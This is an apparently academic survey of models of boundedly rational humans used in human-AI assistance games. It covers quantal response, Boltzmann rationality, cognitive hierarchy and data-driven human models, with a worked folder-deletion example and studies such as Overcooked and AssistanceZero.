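When the person does see the plan first, the result depends on where the noise enters. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), players respond noisily at each decision point separately, which gives the figures in the table. The noise could instead apply to the person's choice of one complete rule for responding to all three plans. Mistakes in responding to a plan that the assistant never uses would then have no effect on the outcome, so the person would make them half the time. Each of the three plans would be an equilibrium at λ = 0.1, because if the assistant switched to another, the person would give it random instructions.

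### What happens as precision grows

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ goes to infinity, though not every Nash equilibrium is a possible limit. In almost all games, the method also selects a single Nash equilibrium by starting at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and following the logit equilibrium along a continuous path as λ rises.

This helps with the coordination game where two players could settle for 1 each instead of 10, even with trembles. On the logit path, both players start by choosing each option half the time. A mismatch earns nothing, so the option that can earn 10 is worth 5 on average and the other is worth 0.5. As λ rises, they choose the better option more often and end up earning 10 each.

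According to *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences*, in games where two players each have two options, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer one for players unsure what the other will do. When the two players share a payoff and have two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one always has the higher payoff, since each player loses more by being the only one to leave it.

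The path can stay at a poor equilibrium. If two goals are equally likely and matching either one earns the same, then at every λ there is an equilibrium in which instructions are meaningless and both players choose at random. The players would start to understand each other only if there were some small asymmetry, such as a slight tendency to take words literally.

The limit need not be trembling-hand perfect either. In the folder example, if the plan is hidden and the assistant also follows the logit rule, making the backup is better than acting at once by 6e, where e is the person's error rate. As λ grows, e shrinks exponentially, so λ × 6e goes to zero and the assistant's probability of acting at once approaches one half. This limit fails Selten's test because the backup plan weakly dominates acting at once.

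Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, avoid the problem by having each player respond to the other's plan with some extra trembles mixed in. These trembles shrink much more slowly than λ grows, so the advantage of the backup increasingly affects choices as λ rises. Every limit of the process is then perfect in games where players choose complete plans at the outset. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, address the same problem in zero-sum games with several moves, also by making the noise in the choice rule vanish faster than the trembles.

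A perfect equilibrium need not be a limiting logit equilibrium. *On the beliefs off the path* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) studies a game that has several perfect equilibria but only one limiting logit equilibrium.

### How the rule became a model of people in reward learning

Game theorists usually use the formula to predict choices from known payoffs. Roboticists often use it in reverse for reward learning, where a machine observes choices and works out what payoffs would explain them.

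In the folder example, hearing "delete A" multiplies the assistant's odds that the person wants A deleted by exp(λd). At λ = 0.1, this factor is about 20 if the person knows the assistant will act at once, but only 1.2 if they know it will ask for confirmation first. The same words are much stronger evidence in the first case because the person had more reason to choose them carefully.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) explains why the rule became so common. The main alternative, training a model to imitate people, takes a lot of data from the setting where the machine will work, and the model may not carry over to other settings. A model that assumes people pursue a reward noisily can learn that reward from little data and predict what people will do in new settings. Robots have used such models to help people reach goals that the robots didn't know at the start,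 with no data beyond the task itself. The rule also gives every action some probability, so one odd action cannot rule out the true goal. Methods that learn from people's comparisons of two outcomes generally use the two-option formula to interpret each comparison.

Assuming a single λ for everyone and every situation is crude. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets precision vary with the situation. People also differ, and a mixture of logit choosers does not behave like one logit chooser. *Quantal Response* reports that a single λ fitted to a mixed population comes out too low on average. Suppose half of an assistant's users have a λ of 0.05 and half have 0.2. If the assistant acts at once, they give wrong instructions 9.2% of the time, which matches a single λ of 0.076, well below the average of 0.125. If it confirms first, their error rate matches a single λ of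 0.124. A designer who fitted λ under one plan would therefore mispredict errors under the other.

### Mistakes that a person repeats

Standard Boltzmann rationality also treats each error as independent of the person's earlier errors. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A model that already includes the person's preference for a short walk still predicts route B for the fifth day, because the first four days do not affect its forecast.

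Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to a person's whole policy π:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following the policy π, and β plays the role of λ. Policies with higher expected reward are more likely, but each person keeps to one policy. When a person takes route A, policies that favour route A become more probable, so the model soon predicts that they will take it again.

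How much an assistant gains from asking again depends on whether a person's errors are independent. Suppose there are two folders and 20% of instructions name the wrong one. If the errors are independent, the chance of two wrong answers in a row is 4%. If some people always confuse the folders and the rest never do, that chance is 20%.

There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies, favouring ones that earn high rewards while keeping them varied. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated runs to predict a person's next action from their actions so far. Neither step used human data, though both relied on knowing the reward.

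They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did almost as well as one trained on a large set of recordings to imitate people, even though it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person.

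The evidence that this makes a better assistant is weaker. Assistants trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but their partner was a program that imitated human players. Assistants that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the higher scores did not come from adapting to the partner during play. A more varied set of training partners may have been enough to produce the improvement.

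The model still assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time. It can learn that a particular person always takes the long way round, but it can't predict in advance a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because it initially treats habits that lose the same amount of reward as about equally likely.

### Can quantal response be wrong?

The logit rule is a special case of a broader theory, in which a random error that averages zero shifts each option's apparent payoff and the player chooses the option that then looks best. The error may stand for a miscalculation, or for something the player cares about that the model leaves out. The theory gives the logit rule when the errors are independent draws from one particular bell-like distribution.

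Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without limits on the errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the errors must be independent or must all have the same distribution, but not if both are required.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows how this can happen, using a construction that also applies to the folders. Suppose the assistant will act at once, and the person judges the payoff of the right instruction correctly. Their error about the wrong instruction is +31 with probability 0.9 and −279 otherwise, so it averages zero. Nine times in ten, the wrong instruction seems to be worth 11 instead of −20, so the person prefers it to the right one. Someone who names the wrong folder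 90% of the time is then in a valid quantal response equilibrium.

Haile and colleagues concluded that a close fit to one game is weak evidence for the theory, not that the theory is false. They add that if any behaviour is compatible with any payoffs, no one can infer unknown payoffs from behaviour. This matters little in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but an assistant trying to infer a person's goal must assume something about how the person errs.

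Goeree and colleagues responded by restricting the choice rule to regular quantal response functions. Such a function gives every option a positive probability, changes smoothly with the payoffs, makes an option more likely when its own payoff rises, and makes better options more likely than worse ones.

These conditions are strict enough to test. In one version of matching pennies, Row wins by matching Column's choice and Column wins by avoiding a match. Raising Row's prize for matching on one side from 1 to 9 does not change Row's choices in a Nash equilibrium, because Row's choices there depend only on Column's payoffs. In a regular equilibrium, Row chooses the side with the larger prize at least half the time, and Column chooses it between a sixth and half of the time. Only a sixth of the possible combinations of these frequencies meet both requirements, and people in experiments do shift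 towards the larger prize. But *S Equilibrium (2023)* describes a game in which no regular rule can account for what most people chose.

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the original objection irrelevant in practice, since applied work nearly always assumes independent errors with the same distribution. But *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 point that, under this assumption, adding a duplicate of an option can greatly change a model's predictions. If a menu lists the wrong folder twice, the logit rule's predicted chance of a wrong instruction at λ = 0.1 rises from 4.7% to 9.1% when the assistant acts at once, although the person has no new way to go wrong.

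Regularity does not determine which plan the assistant should use, either. It implies that the person errs least often if the assistant acts at once, more often if there is a backup and most often if the assistant confirms, but always less than half the time. Some, but not all, regular rules make errors more than 1.25 times as common with the backup as when the assistant acts at once, which is enough to make acting at once the better of those two plans.

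The advantage of acting at once depends on whether the noise grows with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred. If the noise grows in proportion to the loss from a wrong instruction, the error rate is the same under all three plans, and acting at once loses its advantage.

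## Planning for people who reason a few steps ahead: level-k and cognitive hierarchy

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) contrasts level-k models with quantal response equilibrium. In level-k models, people choose the best option given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong because people think only a few steps about what others will do. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose imperfectly but know how often everyone else makes mistakes.

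### Guessing two thirds of the average

The usual illustration is a game that Nagel ran with groups of 15 to 18 people in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Everyone names 0 in the only Nash equilibrium, because players would want to undercut any higher average.

A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random or settles on an obvious one, so their guess is 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and names 22.2. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. In Nagel's first rounds with fractions below one, nearly half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and nobody named 0.

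Thinking more steps ahead does not always help. If most of the group guesses at random, a level-3 player, who names 14.8, will lose to a level-1 player.

A level-2 player in the level-k model ignores level-0 players. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels and correctly estimates the relative sizes of those groups. The player's only mistake is to assume that nobody else thinks as many steps ahead as they do. Camerer and colleagues justify modeling players this way with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

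They also proposed a formula for the share of people at each level:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, and τ is the average number of steps. It follows from assuming that each further step is harder, so that the ratio of people at level k to people at level k − 1 is τ/k. Camerer and colleagues suggested a τ of 1.5 for games without their own estimate, although Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, put it at only 0.51 to 0.59. A τ of 1.5 gives these shares and guesses:

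| Level | Share of people | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The level-2 player in the last column thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, because that is the ratio of 22 to 33. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and name two thirds of it. Players at high levels share almost the same beliefs, which are nearly correct. Under level-k, beliefs instead become less accurate as people think further ahead. For example, a level-5 player is sure that everyone else is at level 4, but fewer than 5% of people are.

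### The cognitive hierarchy and the folders

In the folder example, the person can see the assistant's plan, so they don't have to guess it. The right instruction is best under all three plans, so everyone at level 1 or above gives it. Suppose people at level 0 name one of the two folders at random. If they make up 22% of users, 11.2% of instructions are wrong. Acting at once is then worth 6.65, acting with the backup 7.32, and confirming first 7.78.

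Confirming is the best plan as long as τ is below about 1.7. Its lead is small at 1.61, the median estimate that Camerer and colleagues obtained from 24 sets of guessing-game data, and at 2 the backup is better. An assistant that assumed everyone was at the same level would get a more extreme answer. If it assumed level 0, it would find confirming better by a wide margin. If it assumed level 1, it would expect no mistakes and have no reason to prefer the backup to acting at once.

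Level-0 people make mistakes at the same rate whatever the consequences. An assistant using this model would therefore reject the plan that deletes the folder and every copy of it, although it would favour that plan under quantal response. With 11.2% of instructions wrong and a loss of 1,000 each time, the plan is worth about −102.

In this respect, level 0 resembles a tremble that never vanishes. Camerer and colleagues note that random level-0 play, like trembles, gives every situation some chance of occurring. A level-1 player also never uses a weakly dominated plan. But because the level-0 group does not shrink toward zero, a confirmation can be worth the person's time under this model, which it never is under the refinements.

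People may also think further when more is at stake. Evans and Prokopenko describe a model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta in which a person takes another step of reasoning only if the likely gain exceeds the mental effort. Someone who would answer an assistant's request for confirmation without thinking might stop to think if the assistant were about to delete a folder. Acting at once would become the best plan if it moved slightly more than a third of the level-0 group to a higher level and the other plans moved nobody.

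### Adding noise to the levels

In the models described so far, people above level 0 always choose the option they think is best. The simplest correction is to give people at each level a fixed chance of choosing another option at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a version in which all players make these errors but expect players at lower levels not to.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's quantal level-k model uses the logit rule instead. It has three levels. Level 1 responds noisily to random play, and level 2 responds noisily to its own estimate of how level 1 behaves, which may be wrong. In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, the person at each level responds noisily to the mixture of all lower levels:

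probability of action a at level k ∝ exp(λ × expected payoff of a against levels 0 to k − 1)

Wright and Leyton-Brown use a version of this model that adds people at level 0 beyond the Poisson share. A designer can then raise the number of people who do not think about the other player without changing how the rest are distributed.

In this version of the folders example, 22% of people are at level 0 and everyone else follows the logit rule with λ = 0.1. When nobody was at level 0, acting at once was the best plan at this precision. The table shows what changes.

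| Assistant's plan | Wrong instructions, logit only | Wrong instructions with 22% at level 0 | Value with 22% at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.7% | 14.8% | 5.55 |
| Act with a partial backup | 8.3% | 17.6% | 5.77 |
| Confirm first | 45% | 46% | 7.08 |

With this many people at level 0, acting at once is not the best plan at any precision. Making the backup is best for λ between about 0.2 and 0.44, and confirming is best everywhere else. Between those two values, people above level 0 rarely make a mistake that the backup cannot fully repair, but they are still careless with an assistant that will confirm.

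Evans and Prokopenko propose a related model whose two parameters set how precisely a person chooses and how quickly that precision fades with each further step of reasoning. The model gives equilibrium behaviour if precision does not fade, while a person whose precision fades quickly stops after a few steps. This fits everyday experience, in which "what does she think that I think?" is harder to answer reliably than "what does she think?"

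### Actions that reveal the goal

A second step of reasoning adds nothing in the folder example, because the right instruction is best whatever the assistant does. It matters when the person's best action depends on what the assistant will infer from it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study this with a person and a robot who build one of two four-block shapes together. Only the person knows which shape is the goal. Two blocks are already in a stack. The shorter shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, and the taller one needs one beside it and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each incorrect block.

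| Where the two blocks go | Person wants the short shape | Person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Both beside the stack | 2 | 0 |
| One beside, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| Both on top | −2 | 0 |

The hierarchy starts with H0, a person who builds as if alone. If H0 wants the short shape, only a block beside the stack helps. If H0 wants the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so H0 picks each one half the time.

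R1 is a robot that expects an H0 person. Call its initial belief in the short shape b. When the person puts a block beside the stack, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the short shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability R1 can give the short shape based on one move, even if the person never makes a mistake. With b = 0.2, it is one third. R1 still gives the tall shape twice that probability, so it completes the tall shape by putting the last block on top.

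The person cannot prevent this. Putting the third block on top would convince R1 that they want the tall shape, and R1 would add the last block beside the stack. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the short shape gets the tall one whichever move they make. Lazarski's thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), attributes the limit to treating the person as acting in isolation and the robot as a passive observer.

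The same thing could happen with folders. Suppose the person wants to delete either folder A alone or both A and B, and the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that they want to delete only A. The person deletes A. Someone who wanted both gone would have started with A half the time, so the assistant now thinks there is only a one in three chance that they want to keep B. If it acts on the more likely goal, it deletes B.

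H2 is a person who anticipates R1's response. If R1 always did what it thought best, H2 would gain nothing from this, because both moves lead to the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have H2 expect R1 to choose noisily. With b = 0.2 and a precision of 1 for R1, a block beside the stack leads R1 to put its own block there 34% of the time. After a block on top, R1 is more confident and puts its block on top only 12% of the time. H2's expected payoffs are:

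| H2's move | Wants the short shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the stack | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2's best move is now beside the stack if the goal is the short shape, and on top of the stack if the goal is the tall one. R3, a robot that expects H2, can therefore infer the goal from a single move and complete the right shape, so the pair earns the full 2. The small chance that the imagined R1 makes a mistake breaks the tie, much as a tremble does in an equilibrium refinement.

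Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are best responses to each other in games they call action-separable, so these games don't need a level-4 person or a level-5 robot. In such a game, each goal must have best signals that are not best for any other goal, and the pair must be able to use them and still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions by going through the combinations of goals and moves. They leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals and so only narrows them down.

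The proof also assumes that the person almost never errs. In the example with b = 0.2, if H2 follows the logit rule with a precision of 1, R3 assigns only a 31% probability to the short shape after seeing a block beside the stack, so it builds the tall one. H2's precision has to exceed about 2.7 for the signal to work. The required precision can be much higher if H2 expects R1 to be very precise, because H2's two moves then differ very little in payoff.

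R3 may also treat an action as a signal when the person did not mean it as one. An H0 person who wants the tall shape puts the block beside the stack half the time, and R3 then builds the short one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that R3 still gives the person more control, because there is always some move that leads to the shape they want. But the person has that control only if they know which move to make. The results were calculated for model players, so they do not show whether real people discover the signals.

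### Estimating how far a person thinks

An assistant can start from the share of people at each level in the population and update these probabilities as it watches a particular person. Suppose it uses the basic cognitive hierarchy for the folders, with a 22% chance that the person is at level 0. After one correct instruction, that chance falls to 12.6% and the expected error rate to 6.3%, so the assistant switches from confirming to making a backup. If the instruction is wrong, the chance that the person is at level 0 rises to 100%, because nobody else errs in this model, and the assistant will confirm every instruction from then on.

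The quantal version avoids this overreaction, but an assistant that always confirms learns little about how careful the person would be if it stopped confirming. At λ = 0.1, even people above level 0 often make mistakes if they know the assistant will confirm. A wrong instruction to a confirming assistant raises the probability that the person is at level 0 only from 22% to 24%, and a right one lowers it to 21%.

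Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, applied such updating to a self-driving car. The car initially treated level 1 and level 2 as equally likely for a human driver, and revised this as it watched the other car move. It chose its actions by averaging over both possibilities, and planned for at least a 99% chance of keeping a safe distance over the next three seconds. At a simulated intersection, it went first when the other driver was at level 1 and gave way when they were at level 2.

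Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use a similar idea for tasks in which a person and a robot apply forces at the same time. Before the person is present, a computer finds the best plan for a person who ignores the robot, then the robot's best response to that plan, then the person's best response to that robot, and so on, until it has five plans for the person and five for the robot.

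During the task, the robot estimates which of the five plans the person is following. At the end of each short interval, it calculates where each plan would have taken the system and measures the distance from what really happened. It adds up these errors over time, optionally giving old ones less weight, and converts them into probabilities:

probability of plan j ∝ exp(−β × accumulated error of plan j)

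The robot does not have to measure the person's force directly, but it needs an accurate model of the system, because errors in that model also affect the comparison.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss across all five possibilities. This can differ greatly from the best action for the most likely possibility alone. In the folder example, the most likely kind of person is at level 1 and makes no mistakes, but 22% of people are at level 0, so confirming is worthwhile.

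Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that use the same probabilities. One follows the stored response to the most likely plan, and the other averages the stored responses. The first test was to bring an unstable mathematical system to rest. The score includes both the distance from the target and the effort the players use, so lower is better.

| Robot's method | Accumulated cost | Robot's effort | Person's effort |
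|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 112.4 | 25.8 | 67.6 |
| Response to the likeliest plan | 187.6 | 182.0 | 64.9 |
| Average of stored responses | 155.1 | 122.0 | 62.5 |

The new method reduced the cost by 40.1% and 27.5%. The robot did much less work and the person did slightly more, which might be a poor trade for someone who needs help because they tire easily.

In a second test, with a simulated two-joint robot arm, the new method scored 11.1 (lower is better), while both alternatives scored above 200,000. A gap that large probably reflects the stored responses working badly on the arm more than the value of considering every level. The estimates were also less accurate in this test. For a person who followed the level-3 plan 83% of the time, the robot estimated 36% after a minute, though it did identify level 3 as the most likely.

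The comparisons do not isolate the benefit of using all the probabilities, because the new method also calculates a new action at each step, while the others reuse stored plans. A fairer test would include a method that calculates a new action at each step in response to only the most likely plan. Each test also compared the methods from only one starting position. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues ran the new method from 50 more positions in the first task, but did not report results for the other methods from those positions.

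The people were simulated too, and their actions came from the same bank of plans that the robot used to recognise them. The robot was also given the goal from the start. The results show that the method can work when the model of the person is right. But a real person may do something not in the bank, and the robot would still describe it as a mixture of the five plans.

### The choice of level 0

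Every higher level responds, directly or indirectly, to level 0. Models of this kind all need a starting point that does not involve reasoning about other players, and *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) sets out to define which behaviours qualify. Level 0 can be random, as in the usual guessing game, or skilled, like H0, who plans the whole building task but ignores the robot.

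Camerer and colleagues called random play a "placeholder assumption", but most later work kept it. Wright and Leyton-Brown object that in many games nobody would choose at random or expect others to. Some options are obviously bad for everyone, and a person can avoid them without thinking about the other player.

The recommendation for the folders depends heavily on this choice. With 22% of people at level 0, confirming first is the best plan only if those people name the wrong folder more than about 41% of the time. If they choose at random between two folders, they are wrong 50% of the time. But a person who gives little thought to the assistant may name the folder they have just been looking at, which is usually the right one. If level-0 people are right nine times out of ten, only 2.2% of all instructions are wrong, and making the backup is worth 9.46 against 7.96 for confirming. Random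 choice also makes their error rate rise with the number of folders, reaching 90% with ten.

Changing the assumed level-0 behavior can even reverse what the higher levels do. Li and colleagues assume that a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. Level-1 drivers expect this and drive cautiously, while level-2 drivers expect that caution and drive aggressively. If level-0 drivers gave way to everyone instead, level-1 drivers would be aggressive. Camerer and colleagues describe a similar alternation in a market-entry game, where level-k players at even levels enter exactly when those at odd levels stay out. They consider this implausible and a reason to prefer their own model.

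Level 0 also has to establish what words mean. If the hierarchy starts with a person who names folders at random and an assistant that therefore ignores the names, adding more levels will never make instructions informative. Starting with a person who uses words literally solves this problem. The folder calculations already assume that the assistant and everyone above level 0 understand a folder's name in the ordinary way.

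Some predictions hardly depend on what level 0 is assumed to do. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares a level-0 player who makes the highest or most obvious choice, here 20, with one who chooses at random. A level-1 player asks for 19 in both cases. Against a player who asks for 20, this earns the bonus for certain. Against one who chooses at random, it earns 21 shekels on average, more than any other request. A level-2 player, expecting 19, asks for 18.

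This kind of stability makes a model easier to test, but it can also make wrong predictions harder to fix. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) found that the level-k model predicted bids badly in several auctions. Changing the assumption about level 0 did not always help, because a wide range of assumptions led to the same bids at higher levels. The study also concluded that level-k makes definite predictions only if researchers limit what level 0 can be.

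The same prediction may be more fragile in one game than in another. *S Equilibrium* compares two games in which a level-1 player should choose the same option. Players had similar beliefs about each other in both games, but that option was the best response to a much wider range of beliefs in one game. A level-1 player responds to a single belief, so the model doesn't capture this difference, and an assistant that relies on it would be equally confident in both cases.

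A designer who measures level-0 behaviour in one task may not be able to reuse the result in others. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested this with three games that used the same labelled options. In the first game, players tried to choose the same option. In the second, they tried to choose different options, and in the third, one player hid and the other tried to find them. The payoffs gave no reason to prefer one option over another, so level-0 players should have responded only to the labels and behaved the same way in each game. The results did not fit this assumption. *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k thinking in games with Non-neutral frames* defends the level-k explanation of hide-and-seek games against this criticism. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that the test also assumed the same mix of levels in all three games, so the results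 may instead reflect people thinking further in some games than in others.

Attempts to observe level 0 more directly have given mixed results. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe an experiment by Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman, who pressed people to make a quick first choice in the guessing game and found that these choices looked close to random. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski instead had pairs of teammates send each other written arguments for a number. The level-0 choices in those messages were clearly not random. They were close to what the more strategic players expected from people who did not think about other players, so the strategic players had a fairly accurate starting point for their reasoning.

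## Learning the model of the person from data

The methods so far all start from a theory of how people make mistakes, such as that serious errors are rare or that people think only a few steps ahead. A designer can instead record what people do and fit the model of the person to the records. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) argues that models need real data because people have hundreds of known biases, too many for a simple formula to capture.

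In the folder example, the designer could just count mistakes, without knowing why people make more of them when the assistant confirms first. Suppose people give a wrong instruction 12% of the time when the assistant acts at once and 30% of the time when it confirms first. Acting at once is then worth 6.4 and confirming is worth 7.4, so confirming is better even though it makes people more careless.

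Counting works only if the same situation recurs often. In larger tasks, researchers use behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a neural network learns from records to predict a person's next action in each situation. The designer then treats these predictions as the person's plan and looks for the assistant's best response. Other researchers have trained networks to predict choices in matrix games.

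### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested this approach in 2019 with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which each soup delivered earns the team 20 points. They collected 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of these games to train a model that imitates human players, then trained an assistant by trial and error with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other assistants only with copies of themselves or with other AI players. In simulated tests, a second imitation model, trained on the other half of the games, took the person's place.

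The assistants that trained only with AI players scored very well with each other but much worse with the simulated person. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, some used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. The assistant that trained with the imitation model learned to use both. In a study with 60 people, it scored higher than the other assistants in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

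Its advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out how to get good results from the other assistants, for example by keeping out of their way, which the simulated person could not do.

The benefit also depended on how the assistant used the model. The researchers built a planner that calculated a nearly optimal response to its partner's predicted actions. It did well with an exact model of the simulated person but got stuck in loops with the other imitation model, even though both models came from recordings of the same game.

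### Predicting the goal before choosing an action

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger assistance game, in which a person and an assistant build a house from blocks in Minecraft. Only the person sees an outline of the finished house. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain 1 point for a change that brings the building closer to the goal and lose 1 for a change that takes it further away. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant cannot list them all and update the probability of each one.

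Ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error from rewards) produced assistants that built very little. Most of an assistant's early guesses about where to put a block are wrong, so it learns to stop building before it learns to guess well. Even with changes to the reward and the training method, the best of these assistants built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero, developed by Laidlaw and colleagues, separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the history of the game to estimate which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.

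The assistant then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions in simulation, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, it picks an action for itself, favouring those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

estimated reward = Σ p(θ | history) × R(s, a, b; θ), summed over the goals θ

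This is the same kind of average that gave each plan its value in the folder example, but AssistanceZero calculates it for every block.

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action and favours the actions that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search results, and its predictions closer to the real goal and the partner's real actions. With an imitation model as the partner, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game. A version that could not remember earlier actions contributed nothing.

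### Eight models of the person

Training an assistant this way requires a simulated partner, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two maximise reward and use no human data. One uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with added randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other uses AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Three others imitate people, and the last three use piKL, which combines imitation with search.

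The human data came from only five people, who built houses in 18 sessions. They worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player as their assistant in the other half. The researchers trained imitation and piKL models on each half separately and on all 18 sessions.

The table gives each model's cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action a person took, so lower is better. A cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The last column shows how much of a house each model built alone in ten minutes.

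| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
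| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models predict people badly and build much too fast. After five minutes, they have finished at least 96% of the house, while people have built 42%. The imitation models predict individual actions best but build too slowly. After 20 minutes, the one trained on all sessions has built only 71% of the house, while people have built 95%.

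Imitation models fall behind because small errors accumulate. If the model makes an unusual move, it can reach a situation that is not in the records, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. With a 1% chance of going astray at each action, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 actions. A person who goes astray can usually recover because they know what they are trying to build.

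### Combining imitation with search

piKL gives the model this sense of purpose by using search to improve on the imitated actions while staying close to them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for games where imitation models played worse than the experts they learned from. If τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to action a, one version of the method leads to

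probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(λQ(a))

where Q(a) is the action's expected value and λ is again the precision. At λ = 0 this is pure imitation, and as λ grows, the model pays more attention to payoffs. If τ gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the logit rule. piKL therefore extends quantal response by starting from what people usually do instead of from random choice.

In chess, adding search to a model of strong amateurs raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In the strategy game Diplomacy, piKL matched the imitation model's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of precisions to represent players of different skill, then trains an assistant to work with them.

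For Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues used a tree-search version of piKL and tuned it to balance predicting accurately with building at a human speed. The search tries only some of the possible actions and gives the rest a probability of zero, so the cross-entropy would be infinite if a real person took even one of the untried actions. To fix this, they replaced the search's probabilities with an approximation of what an endless search would produce, which gives every action a nonzero probability.

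The piKL models plan as though the assistant will do nothing, much like H0, the person in the block-stacking example who builds as if alone. The models can respond to what the assistant has already built, but they don't account for what it will do next.

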